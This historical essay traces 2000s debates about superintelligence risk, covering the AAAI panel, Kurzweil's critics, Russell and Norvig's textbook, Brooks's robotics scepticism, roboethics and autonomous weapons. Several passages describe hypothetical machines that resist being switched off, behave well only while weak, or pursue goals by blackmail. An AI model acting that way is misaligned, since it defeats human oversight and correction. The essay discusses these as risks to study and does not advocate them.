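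The first subgroup also suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. This fits awkwardly with the call for better definitions, because if nobody had defined an intelligence explosion well enough to work out its likelihood, the panel had little basis for assuring the public that the likelihood was low. A member could answer that scientists reasonably give low odds to a vague prediction with no working system behind it, and that whoever makes the prediction has to prove it. That rule is sensible for deciding what to believe but less helpful for deciding what to prepare for.

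The panel also gave no numbers. A "low likelihood" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, and could refer to the next decade or to all time. This matters because the case for early work did not require superintelligence to be likely. A panel member who put the chance at 5 per cent could have called it unlikely, yet that estimate would have been enough to support the advocates' argument. AAAI had asked about timing, and the word was in the title of Tambe's subgroup, but in the interim report that subgroup dealt with "shorter-term challenges" and gave no dates.

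Horvitz and Selman explained more fully why they saw no emergency. They had chosen Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. They wanted to show the same responsibility and write an equally crisp report, but thought the two situations were otherwise different. The biologists had suddenly acquired a powerful new ability and had halted some experiments while they considered the dangers. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

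The contrast was accurate in 2009. The biologists could write safety rules for experiments they already knew how to perform, while AI researchers had no comparable experiment to regulate. But the advocates saw the lack of an emergency as a reason to start work on safety, because they doubted there would be time once the dangerous ability existed.

### The press and the missing final report

The chairs and six other members presented the study at an AI conference in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Later that month it reached the front page of The New York Times, under a headline that suggested almost the opposite of the panel's main finding. The article began with scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control. It mentioned only further down that they generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences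 and the idea that intelligence might spring up by itself on the internet. Fortnow thought it read a bit like bad science fiction. *New Scientist* followed with "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?", which appears in the press list of AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*.

Horvitz told the newspaper that researchers might do some work in a high-security laboratory, but the interim report proposed no limits on research. Paul Berg, who had organised the biologists' meeting in 1975, advised scientists to talk to the public early. He thought people had waited too long to discuss genetically modified food, and by then the two sides were talking past each other.

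The newspaper expected a report later that year, and Horvitz and Selman described theirs as interim. A final version seems never to have appeared. The 2012 reprint of their interim report, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, described the final one as not yet issued. In 2026 AAAI's page about the panel had only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena.

Advocates of preparation complained, correctly, that the panel had never published an argument for its lack of alarm. Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the scientists' reasons with the public but did not set them out. Readers have to piece the reasons together from remarks in the report and in interviews, and from what other researchers wrote at the time.

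### No known route to a human-level machine

In 2009 AI researchers had good methods for many separate tasks, but no accepted plan for turning those methods into general intelligence. Without a plan, they could not estimate how much work remained. They also could not test a safeguard, because they did not know what kind of machine it would have to control.

Drew McDermott, who had described the possible collapse of the AI boom back in 1984, applied this kind of scepticism to Kurzweil. His review of *The Singularity Is Near*, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (McDermott, 2006), appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, where Goertzel replied the following year. Proulx (2007), who summarised the reply, lists three of McDermott's criticisms:

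1. Kurzweil had not proved that a singularity was near.
2. Even if scientists managed to scan a brain into a computer, they would still not understand intelligence.
3. It was unrealistic to expect machines to increase their own abilities without limit.

The second point is a problem for Kurzweil, who expected brain scanning to supply the software. A perfect copy of a brain might be as hard to understand as the original. Engineers could run it, perhaps at higher speed, without knowing which parts they should change to improve its thinking. Kurzweil could answer that a copy would be much easier to study than a living brain, since researchers could stop it, examine any part and restart it. That would surely help, but nobody could say whether it would save five years or fifty.

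Goertzel (2007), in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, found McDermott's case against self-improving AI "wanting". He thought general AI deserved a place in the field even though it may take a very long time, just as unified theories do in physics. But he agreed that Kurzweil was too confident, and he wanted confidence intervals around Kurzweil's predictions.

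Goertzel and Kurzweil both considered human-level AI achievable within decades, but they disagreed about how to build it. Kurzweil looked to brain scans, while Goertzel proposed putting learning programs into online virtual worlds, perhaps as talking parrots in the game-like world Second Life, where thousands of human users would teach them to speak. More humanlike characters could follow. Goertzel thought this might produce human-level AI before anyone could emulate a whole brain. A sceptic could reasonably conclude from the disagreement that neither man knew how to build it.

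Jan Van den Bussche, a computer scientist who commented on Fortnow's post, accepted that humans are machines but wondered whether they would ever understand themselves well enough to program a computer to think as they do.

His doubt did not settle the matter, because people do not have to understand intelligence to produce it. Evolution produced it without any understanding, and Moravec was counting on programs that would learn much of what they needed. If such a program succeeded, its makers might know little about how it worked, which would be one more reason to worry about controlling it. That nobody knew how to build machine intelligence was therefore a strong reason to doubt anyone who claimed to know when it would arrive, but a weaker reason to think it was far off.

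### Slow progress and broken promises

Researchers also based their expectations on the pace of their own work. After half a century they had programs that played chess at grandmaster level and robots that could drive a car, but nothing close to general intelligence. If progress continued at that rate, the field would have decades to notice a danger and respond. Selman later recalled, in *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had felt "no high urgency for immediate action". He thought that mood had changed among many researchers within five years.

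Horvitz and Selman observed that practical applications were spreading faster and that ready-made tools were giving more developers access to advanced methods. They didn't discuss Moravec's argument that faster computers would speed up the field.

Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, attributed the panel's outlook to disappointment. In a comment printed with the 2012 reprint, he wrote that without a breakthrough, people naturally think of AI as the narrow systems they already have. He thought a breakthrough inspired by brain research might come fairly soon, and mentioned deep learning, which trains programs with many layers of processing. He wrote that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

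In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 presentation about a long-running successor to the panel, Grosz gave deep learning as an example of a surprise that might cause a jump in capabilities. She listed this among the panel's findings, but the 2009 report doesn't mention deep learning, and she may have added the example in hindsight.

Unmet promises from the past also made researchers cautious. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth College meeting that launched AI as a field suggested that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of its main problems in a single summer. Russell notes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that researchers are still working on all of them. Early machine learning and machine translation disappointed their backers in the late 1960s, and expert systems did the same two decades later.

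These failures made AI researchers suspicious of predicted dates, especially from people who did not have to build the machines. They also gave the profession a practical reason to distance itself from Kurzweil, because when an AI boom ended, funding fell for careful researchers as well as for those who had made the promises. Horvitz and Selman added that predictions of utopia and catastrophe both frighten the public, because both involve losing control of the machines. The panel's members would therefore have had some reason to sound reassuring even if they were privately unsure. The advocates had the opposite incentive, since their donors were paying them to work on the danger.

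A history of missed deadlines is good evidence against a confident forecast such as Kurzweil's 2029, but it has no bearing on Omohundro's argument that a machine with the wrong goal would resist correction. That argument doesn't depend on when such a machine is built.

### More immediate harms

The panel did see dangers in AI, mostly in systems that already existed or soon would. One subgroup expected that criminals and hostile governments might use machine learning in computer viruses, which could quietly study a person or an organisation for a long time before doing damage. The chairs knew of no such attack but wanted researchers to prepare defences before there was evidence of one. They were willing to prepare for a danger that had not yet occurred, provided they could see how existing methods might lead to it.

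Participants also talked about criminals using synthetic speech to impersonate people and software that mines personal information from phones. According to The New York Times, they considered robots that kill without human control either already here or close. They also worried about machines replacing workers. Mitchell had arrived optimistic about AI and convinced that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to speak out, chiefly about the vast amounts of data that others collect about people's lives.

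The ethics subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake in choosing a medical treatment or a military target. It also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings. Horvitz had recently built a medical program of this kind. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A doctor who said he had no time to offer such sympathy himself told Horvitz that it was a great idea.

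A researcher could think these problems should come first without believing that superintelligence was impossible. Someone who designs a medical program that explains its reasoning can try it on doctors and learn within months whether it works, but there is no superintelligence on which to test a safeguard, and a researcher could spend a career on a method that turns out to be irrelevant. The advocates answered that hardly anyone was studying the larger problem.

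Some of the panel's nearer-term problems would also matter for a much more capable machine. Horvitz and Selman wanted systems that could explain their goals and uncertainties and hand control smoothly back to people. Vinge, who still expected a singularity, agreed in his comment on the 2012 reprint that people and machines needed to collaborate better, and he thought this and continued discussion were the most important measures for a good outcome.

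### Russell and Norvig's textbook

Meanwhile, AI students were reading about superintelligence in their standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which more than a thousand universities used. Russell became interested in the subject partly through David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of famous critics what follows if everyone agrees with them. The critics are confused because they have only thought about winning the argument. Russell thought of asking the leaders of AI a similar question. The first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions.

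The third edition came out at about the same time as the panel's interim report and went much further. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reproduces parts of its discussion of six risks. The first five, such as unemployment and a loss of accountability, received a paragraph or two each. The sixth was that success in AI might end the human race, and it took up three and a half pages. Russell and Norvig described three ways in which an AI system could cause a disaster:

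- It could misjudge the situation. A missile defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions.
- It could have the wrong goal. A machine told to minimise human suffering might kill everyone, because people find ways to suffer even in paradise.
- It could learn to behave in ways that its designers never intended. They considered this the most serious danger, and the only one unique to AI.

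They also explained why a fixed goal would not solve the third problem. A powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of its day would now be fighting to restore slavery. But a machine that revises its own values might notice that people feel free to kill insects, partly because insects have primitive brains, and apply the same reasoning to humans. After describing Omohundro's chess program, they concluded that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

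MIRI was delighted with the exposure, but some readers of *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 post about the same passages, were less sure that the book described Yudkowsky's ideas correctly. Russell and Norvig presented Friendly AI as a problem of mechanism design, with "checks and balances" on evolving systems. In economics, mechanism design means writing rules under which several self-interested parties produce a good result. One reader objected that Yudkowsky did not think this was the challenge, and suspected that Russell and Norvig had either misread him or quietly disagreed. Another thought they were simplifying for beginners.

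The discussion came in chapter 26 of 27, where a student interested only in building systems could easily miss it. It shows that two leading researchers took the question seriously in 2009, but it is poor evidence that many colleagues agreed. According to Russell, the people worrying about superhuman AI at the time were mostly outsiders.

The fourth edition (2020) moved the subject to the opening chapter. Russell and Norvig now argued in their own voice that the usual way of building AI, giving a machine a complete objective to pursue, was probably wrong in the long run. A chess program able to reason beyond the board might try to win by blackmailing its opponent, or by bribing the audience to rustle papers while the opponent was thinking. They proposed machines that try to achieve what people want while remaining uncertain what that is. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission, and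 to let people switch it off, because if they want to, that is evidence that it is about to make a mistake.

The change partly reflects a shift in Russell's own views. By 2013 he thought this might be the most important question facing humanity. Most of the book had not yet changed, however. Russell and Norvig called it "perhaps unfortunate" that almost all AI research had assumed a fixed objective, and acknowledged that almost all their technical chapters therefore did too.

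## How roboticists saw it

Roboticists shared the AI researchers' doubts about the predicted dates, and their own work gave them another reason for caution. Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Good wrote about what a machine might decide to do once it could outthink people, but said little about how it would see, move or handle things. Roboticists spent most of their careers on those problems and still couldn't solve many of them. Brooks, the best-known roboticist to join the debate, saw no reason in principle why human-level machines couldn't exist, but he expected them to arrive slowly. Many of his colleagues worried more about the robots that households and armies were already buying.

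### What robots could do in the 2000s

At the start of the decade, robots welded parts on assembly lines, inspected nuclear plants and explored other planets. In *Humanoid Robots*, Adams, Breazeal and colleagues thought these robots were still far from the intelligence and flexibility of robots in fiction.

The most successful home robot was the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that iRobot launched in 2002. Baker (2008) explained in *Not Quite HAL 9000, But It Vacuums* that its sensors let it adjust to different floors and avoid obstacles. The early models had no map of the house, so they moved in spirals and along walls until they had probably covered the floor. iRobot also made the PackBot, a small tracked machine that soldiers used against roadside bombs. According to company figures reported in *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit* (Lamis 2007), by September 2007 iRobot had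 sold more than 2.5 million home robots, and 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 military robots in Afghanistan and Iraq were PackBots.

Humanoid robots attracted more attention than other robots but did less. Honda unveiled the walking robot ASIMO in 2000, and Sony developed a smaller one, QRIO, in 2003 but never sold it. A Honda humanoid rang the bell at the stock exchange in February 2002, but Brooks said in Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002) that people had controlled almost everything it did.

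Driverless cars made the fastest progress. In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert by itself, and the best entry traveled just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and the winner, Stanford's Stanley, took just under seven hours. Two years later six cars completed a course through a mock town, where they had to obey traffic laws and deal with other vehicles.

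A roboticist could conclude from these contests that robots could improve very quickly when engineers had a clear target, but that each success applied to a narrow task. Stanley followed a route that the organisers had supplied as a list of coordinates, and neither it nor a Roomba could do the other's job.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox, though Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others also described it in the 1980s.

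Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them large, highly efficient brain systems for it. Abstract reasoning is very recent, so people may find it hard mainly because their brains are poorly equipped for it. People also do most of their seeing and moving unconsciously, so they underestimate how much work it takes. Kurzweil (2002) recalls in *Review of Flesh and Machines* that in 1966 Minsky tried to solve computer vision in a single summer. In 2002, Brooks told Salon that vision systems could track moving objects and recognise faces, but could not reliably tell a cup from a tape dispenser or a telephone.

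Allen Newell, another of AI's founders, disputed the contrast. The encyclopedia article *Moravec's paradox* quotes him as saying in 1983 that it was a "myth" that higher reasoning was the easy part. He had a point, since programs reasoned badly about everyday life, as the builders of Cyc discovered. They reasoned well in chess because a few rules define the game completely. The paradox is better described as a contrast between tasks that people can specify fully and tasks that they can't.

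Roboticists had a good reason to be unimpressed by Deep Blue. If formal reasoning is the easier part of intelligence, building a machine that beats the world chess champion may involve little progress on the harder part.

Moravec and Brooks agreed that perception was hard for machines but disagreed about why. Moravec thought the main reason was the amount of computing power it took, so his forecast depended on cheaper computers solving the problem. Brooks thought researchers were missing an idea, and he told Salon that he was waiting for "two or three young Einsteins" to work out what vision systems lacked.

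Cheaper computing also helped robotics less than it helped software. In slides for a 2008 talk at a French robotics laboratory, Brooks estimated that the computing power a dollar could buy grew by a factor of 1.45 a year, or about fortyfold in a decade. He compared this with the cost of mechanical parts. A chip can store or process the same information with ever smaller components, but an arm that lifts a heavy box still needs a strong motor. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's later guess that physical systems might be four times larger than necessary, and that their price might eventually fall by the same factor. Kurzweil's law might therefore hold for a robot's computer without making the rest of the robot much cheaper.

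### Brooks's case for a gradual arrival

In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), Brooks describes people as "nothing more than a highly ordered collection of biomolecules", as quoted in O'Reilly's hostile chapter "Flesh and Machines: The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks". Brooks argued that if people are machines that follow physical rules, engineers could in principle build other machines with intelligence, emotions and consciousness. He was less sure that people were clever enough to do it. He told Salon that a raccoon has skilful paws, but nobody expects it to build a robot raccoon.

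The roboticist Rodney Brooks agreed with Kurzweil that computers would match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades, but not that this would produce a mind. According to Kurzweil's review, Brooks complained that Kurzweil had no prescription for the software and had neglected the body's part in thought, as well as the hormones and other chemicals that surround the brain's cells. Brooks suspected that biology depended on some principle that scientists had not yet discovered, which he called "the juice".

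Kurzweil answered that hormones carry relatively little information and would be easier to model than neurons, and that a machine could have a robotic or virtual body. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but neither helps if an unknown principle is missing. Brooks, however, couldn't say what the principle was or how anyone would test for it. His best evidence was indirect. Four decades of work on vision had not produced a machine that could identify the objects on a desk.

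Brooks also rejected the idea that a dangerous machine might suddenly appear. He compared a lone genius building a monster to somebody building a 747 in his backyard. He expected engineers to build robots one after another over several decades, keeping the features people liked and dropping the rest. "We're going to decide when we don't like uppity robots," he told Salon, and he expected engineers to add controls at that point.

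At the 2007 Singularity Summit he was more willing to extrapolate. Lamis reports that he showed a film of a 1978 robot cart that had taken six hours to travel 20 metres, and compared the cart with Stanley. He calculated that the distance a robot could drive by itself had doubled every two years. The arithmetic is right, since Stanley's course was about 10,600 times as long, which is a little over thirteen doublings in 27 years. But comparing two machines with different tasks can't show that progress between them was steady or that it would continue.

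Brooks's other example shows the danger of extrapolating exponential growth. He said that a $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2003 and assumed that its capacity would double every year. At that rate, it would hold about 1.3 million gigabytes by 2020, enough for every film ever made. The $399 iPod on sale in 2020 held 256 gigabytes. In a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks himself used the iPod to show that exponential growth can stop when customers no longer need more.

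Brooks gave his fullest statement of the position in June 2008 in *The Singularity*, a special report by the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that the singularity would be "a period, not an event". Companies would deploy increasingly capable machines for ordinary economic reasons, and truly human-like machines would eventually emerge, though he strongly suspected not before 2030. Meanwhile, people would add sensors and other devices to their bodies, so there would be no separate "us" for the machines to overthrow. People would stay a step ahead of the machines by putting the newest technology into their own heads.

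This argument is strongest for physical robots. A factory has to build each one, customers have to pay for it, and a bad model sells poorly or goes back to the manufacturer. Software spreads much faster, because anyone with enough computers can copy it. The 747 comparison also doesn't rule out danger from a large company, since large companies build 747s. If a machine behaves well only while it is weak, as Omohundro's chess program might, its makers may see no reason to add controls until it can resist them.

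The prediction that people would stay ahead of machines also depended on brain implants improving as quickly as computers. In 2002 Brooks cited cochlear implants, which allowed tens of thousands of deaf people to hear. Restoring a lost sense falls far short of letting a healthy person think as fast as an advanced machine.

Brooks later became more pessimistic about dates, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) he put machines as intelligent and conscious as people well over 100 years away. He was not worried about them, because nobody could imagine the world in which they would arrive, and he called such worrying a "fun parlor game". The advocates could accept his uncertainty and reach the opposite conclusion, because if nobody could foresee how such machines would arrive, people could not be sure of having a century to prepare.

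### Four yardsticks, and where they stand in 2026

Brooks did offer a way to judge progress. By the middle of the decade he had two goals for his research, a toddler's object recognition and a six-year-old's dexterity, according to Spinney, in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*. His 2008 essay listed four abilities that any true general AI would need:

- recognising objects as well as a two-year-old;
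- using language as well as a child of four;
- handling things as deftly as a six-year-old;
- understanding other people as well as a child of eight.

Brooks thought it might take 10 years or 100 to build a machine with all four abilities. Ten years after making that estimate, he explained what he meant by each in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV*. He wanted general competence rather than good performance on a test, and he proposed no formal tests because he thought researchers would learn to game them. Instead, informed people would judge a machine after spending a long time with it. The drawback is that nobody can say exactly when a machine has passed, and a sceptic can always look for another gap.

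**Object recognition** has improved enormously since 2012 because of deep learning. Brooks wrote that a two-year-old can recognise a chair unlike any she has seen, judge whether a rock would make a good seat, and learn what a giraffe is from a single drawing. Computers now routinely tell a cup from a telephone, and programs trained on both pictures and text can often explain what an unfamiliar object is for. These programs match many of the child's results, but they learn differently, from vast collections of images.

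Language has produced the biggest surprise. Large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, write far better than any four-year-old. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks admitted that they were more fluent than anyone had expected. Their fluency is the most awkward result for the theory of embodiment, because they achieved it without any experience of the physical world, which researchers had long expected a machine to need before it could use words well.

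Brooks does not think the models have caught up with children in every respect. They produce what sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. When he asked ChatGPT for help with Apple's new chips, it recommended program functions that did not exist. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his annual review of his own forecasts, Brooks (2026) conceded that he had been too optimistic in expecting a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025. A four-year-old can follow a conversation among several people and tell from a speaker's gaze and tone who should answer. Machines have clearly passed the standard for written language, but the case is weaker for conversation in a crowded room.

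Machines are furthest behind people in dexterity. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks and safely pick up a cat. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Companies such as Tesla and Figure are trying to do better by having humanoid robots learn from videos of people at work. According to Deccan Herald, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla's robot could be five times as productive as a person, because it can work day and night, and that it would be an excellent surgeon. Brooks called such hopes "pure fantasy thinking" (Fortune, 2025).

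His main argument is that video leaves out touch. In an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although she could still see everything and move her fingers normally. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

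Brooks argued that machines' success in learning speech, images and language from large amounts of data did not show that they could learn dexterity in the same way, because engineers had carefully prepared the data in all three cases. Speech programs, for example, receive sound already split into frequency bands by methods from the telephone industry, which had spent decades finding out what a listener needs to hear. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and playing back touch. He also thought the companies were wrong to teach robots to respond immediately to what their sensors detect, because people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

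The experiment is strong evidence that touch matters to people, but weaker evidence about robots, which might learn to rely on something else. Language models had already succeeded without an ingredient that most experts thought essential. Brooks accepted that he might be wrong to doubt that robots could learn dexterity, but he was confident that the companies had the wrong data. He also had a commercial interest, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and some investors had asked why it didn't build humanoids. But several founders of humanoid companies were also playing down expectations at the end of 2025.

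Brooks predicted in the scorecard that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Suction grippers had become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, but hands with jointed fingers had improved very slowly. In his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he wrote that no laboratory had yet shown a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps. He had also not seen a reliable demonstration of a robot helping an old person out of bed or onto a toilet. By then iRobot had put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

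Social understanding is the hardest of the four to judge. An eight-year-old knows that other people can have mistaken beliefs. If a toy is moved from one box to another while somebody is out of the room, the child expects that person to look in the first box. Language models often answer written versions of this problem correctly, but such puzzles are common in their training text. Brooks wanted a machine that could also infer what people want from their actions and offer help without being asked. He does not expect any robot before 2050 to understand the existence of humans as well as a six-year-old does.

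The results fit Moravec's paradox only in part. Dexterity has come last, as the paradox suggests, but machines also learned to recognise objects, which was supposed to be hard. For the argument about superintelligence, the order in which machines gain the four abilities matters less than whether they need all of them. Bostrom's definition mentions scientific creativity and social skills but not dexterity. A machine without dexterity might still qualify, and it could pay or persuade people to do its manual work.

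### What roboticists did worry about

Roboticists developed their own ethics at about the same time as the advocates of preparation, but with different machines in mind. Gianmarco Veruggio, who built underwater robots in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics" and helped to organise its first international symposium, in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004. There, roboticists met philosophers, lawyers and social scientists to discuss what robot designers owe to everyone else.

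The European Robotics Research Network, EURON, then paid for a workshop in Genoa, which led to the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006). Veruggio and his colleagues examined each type of machine, including humanoids, factory robots, domestic helpers, surgical robots, weapons and toys, and asked about safety, privacy, lost jobs and who would be responsible for an accident. They focused on the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. They looked about a decade ahead and considered it premature to examine consciousness, free will or emotions in machines, so they set aside whether robots deserve rights.

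That boundary made sense for a document about the robots of 2006 to 2016, none of which was conscious as far as anyone could tell. But it does not address Omohundro's argument, in which the danger comes from competent planning. His chess program has no feelings, yet it resists being switched off. A machine could plan competently long before anyone had to decide whether it had dignity.

British researchers took an even more practical approach. In September 2010 the research councils for engineering and for the arts and humanities brought together a group of experts, who wrote five principles of robotics. In summary, they are:

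1. Designers should not make robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots should not deceive vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
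5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Asimov's fictional laws were instructions to robots, but the group addressed its rules to people because it wanted to prevent manufacturers from blaming the machine when something went wrong. Legal responsibility gives companies a strong reason to be careful as long as a court can order compensation after an accident and the company can repair the product. People who warned about superintelligence worried that nobody would be able to repair the machine and that the accident might leave no court to order compensation.

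An off switch raised different problems for superintelligence theorists and roboticists. Omohundro asked why a machine would let anyone switch it off. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a walking humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby. Brooks noted in his 2026 scorecard that companies were still working on this problem. Engineers can study it on existing machines, and a standards body can write a rule about it. Neither was possible for Omohundro's problem in 2008, which helps to explain why it attracted so few roboticists.

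Roboticists disagreed most sharply about armed robots. At the 2007 Summit, Brooks stressed that none of the PackBots in the field carried weapons, and asked when robots should be allowed to choose their own targets. According to Lamis, Brooks avoided a question about whether it was right to develop advanced robots for the US government, replying that scientists must be mindful of what their inventions do.

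Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began warning the public about autonomous weapons that year. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and Sharkey argued that no robot could do this. Programmers could not give it a usable definition of a civilian, because the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol defines one largely as someone who is not a combatant. A robot would also have to judge whether the likely harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody could punish it if it judged badly. In 2009 Sharkey and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Governments began discussing such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014.

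Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose research the US Army funded, thought robots might eventually behave better than soldiers. Robots would not shoot out of fear, anger or revenge, and could take risks to identify a target because they had no need to protect themselves. His low opinion of human conduct was supported by a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

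Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that prevents a robot from firing unless its orders require the attack and no rule of war forbids it. In a simulated test, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. But in a simulation, the program can be given the fighters' identity and location. A real drone would have to work these out from its sensors, and Sharkey doubted that it could. Arkin agreed that robots were not ready and later supported a moratorium until they could meet the standard.

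Arkin and Yudkowsky were both trying to make a machine behave well without supervision. Arkin could start from written laws because his robot had one kind of decision to make and an army would choose its mission, but Yudkowsky had no such laws to start from because his machine might face any situation. The dangers also differed. Sharkey's robot kills a civilian because it mistakes her for a soldier, while Bostrom's paperclip maker could kill her even if it identified her correctly.

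## The charge that the singularity was faith, not science

In his essay for IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report, *The Singularity*, Brooks treated the singularity as a forecast that was probably wrong. Some other contributors denied that it was a proper forecast and compared it with religion.

The charge combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the idea of the singularity resembles religion, which critics can show by comparing texts. The second is that people believe in it for religious reasons, such as fear of death, which requires evidence about the believers. The third is that the idea is therefore false, which only evidence about technology can show.

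### The "rapture of the geeks"

Many American evangelicals believe in the rapture, the moment when God will lift the faithful to heaven. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to IEEE Spectrum's special report, the editor Glenn Zorpette repeated a joke that the singularity was "the rapture of the geeks". He wrote that people in every culture have longed to escape death, and that many believers in the singularity hoped to do so by uploading their minds into computers. He was suspicious of the predicted dates because the advances would come just in time to save the people predicting them.

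This suspicion fits Kurzweil, who turned 60 that year and would be 97 in 2045. It explains Joy and Yudkowsky less well, because they feared that the machines would kill everyone. Zorpette believed that the brain is a computer and that a machine would eventually reproduce everything it does, including consciousness, but he disagreed with Kurzweil about immortality and the timetable. He cited flaws in the supporters' neuroscience, but he also wrote that "we all know it's wrong", which is only an appeal to intuition.

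Zorpette cited the report's essay on the mind, by the science journalist John Horgan, for the view that Kurzweil's timetable underestimates how intricate the brain is. According to the sceptics' website Skepchick, Horgan also used the rapture comparison, and in 2010 he called Kurzweil and his followers a cult. In the site's view, Kurzweil had encouraged this by appearing in a documentary with a circle of light floating around his head.

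The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi expected machines to become conscious eventually. They argued that consciousness depends on how much information a system holds as a whole, beyond what its parts hold separately. Each pixel in a camera sensor works independently, so they didn't consider the sensor conscious, even though a million pixels can record an astronomical number of patterns. As a test of consciousness, they suggested asking a machine to describe a picture concisely. No program came close in 2008. AI models now do this routinely, but few researchers would accept it as proof of consciousness. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require consciousness.

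The magazine also asked well-known scientists and business people for short answers, and they disagreed widely:

- Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. He recalled the domed cities and jet-pack commuting that futurists had promised in his childhood.
- Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, thought it unlikely for at least a long time, but admitted that he did not know why he felt that way.
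- Hofstadter thought it might happen, though probably not for a couple of centuries, and expected the consequences to be enormous.
- John Casti, who built computer simulations of social systems, considered the idea scientifically and philosophically sound and questioned only the date.
- Gordon Bell of Microsoft broadly supported it but could not see which steps would lead there.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, expected machines more intelligent than people but no runaway growth. The chip manufacturer T. J. Rodgers said that if singularities existed, people would have seen one by now, although the singularity was a prediction about the future.

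In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, Hofstadter also said that Kurzweil's future would mean the end of human life and that he preferred a world where computers were still very stupid. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, accepted that superintelligent machines might exist within a century, but thought this less likely than many of his fellow enthusiasts did. He also thought the possibility was no excuse for neglecting war, poverty and disease. Such answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists had dismissed the singularity as a religion, and most of the disagreement was about probability and timing.

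### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, wrote the report's most sustained attack on the reasoning. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he denied that technological progress was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. During those years, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought computing and the birth-control pill were the only inventions of his own lifetime with a comparable effect.

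Nordmann also objected to extending Moore's law to other fields. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that these interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. He replied that sending the bits took intense concentration, and that removing the need for it would require far more knowledge of how thoughts relate to events in the brain.

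The enthusiasts were too optimistic, but the field moved faster than Nordmann's tone suggested. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported implants that let two paralysed women communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of conversation. Both teams used machine learning to decode the signals, so progress in computing did carry over to another field.

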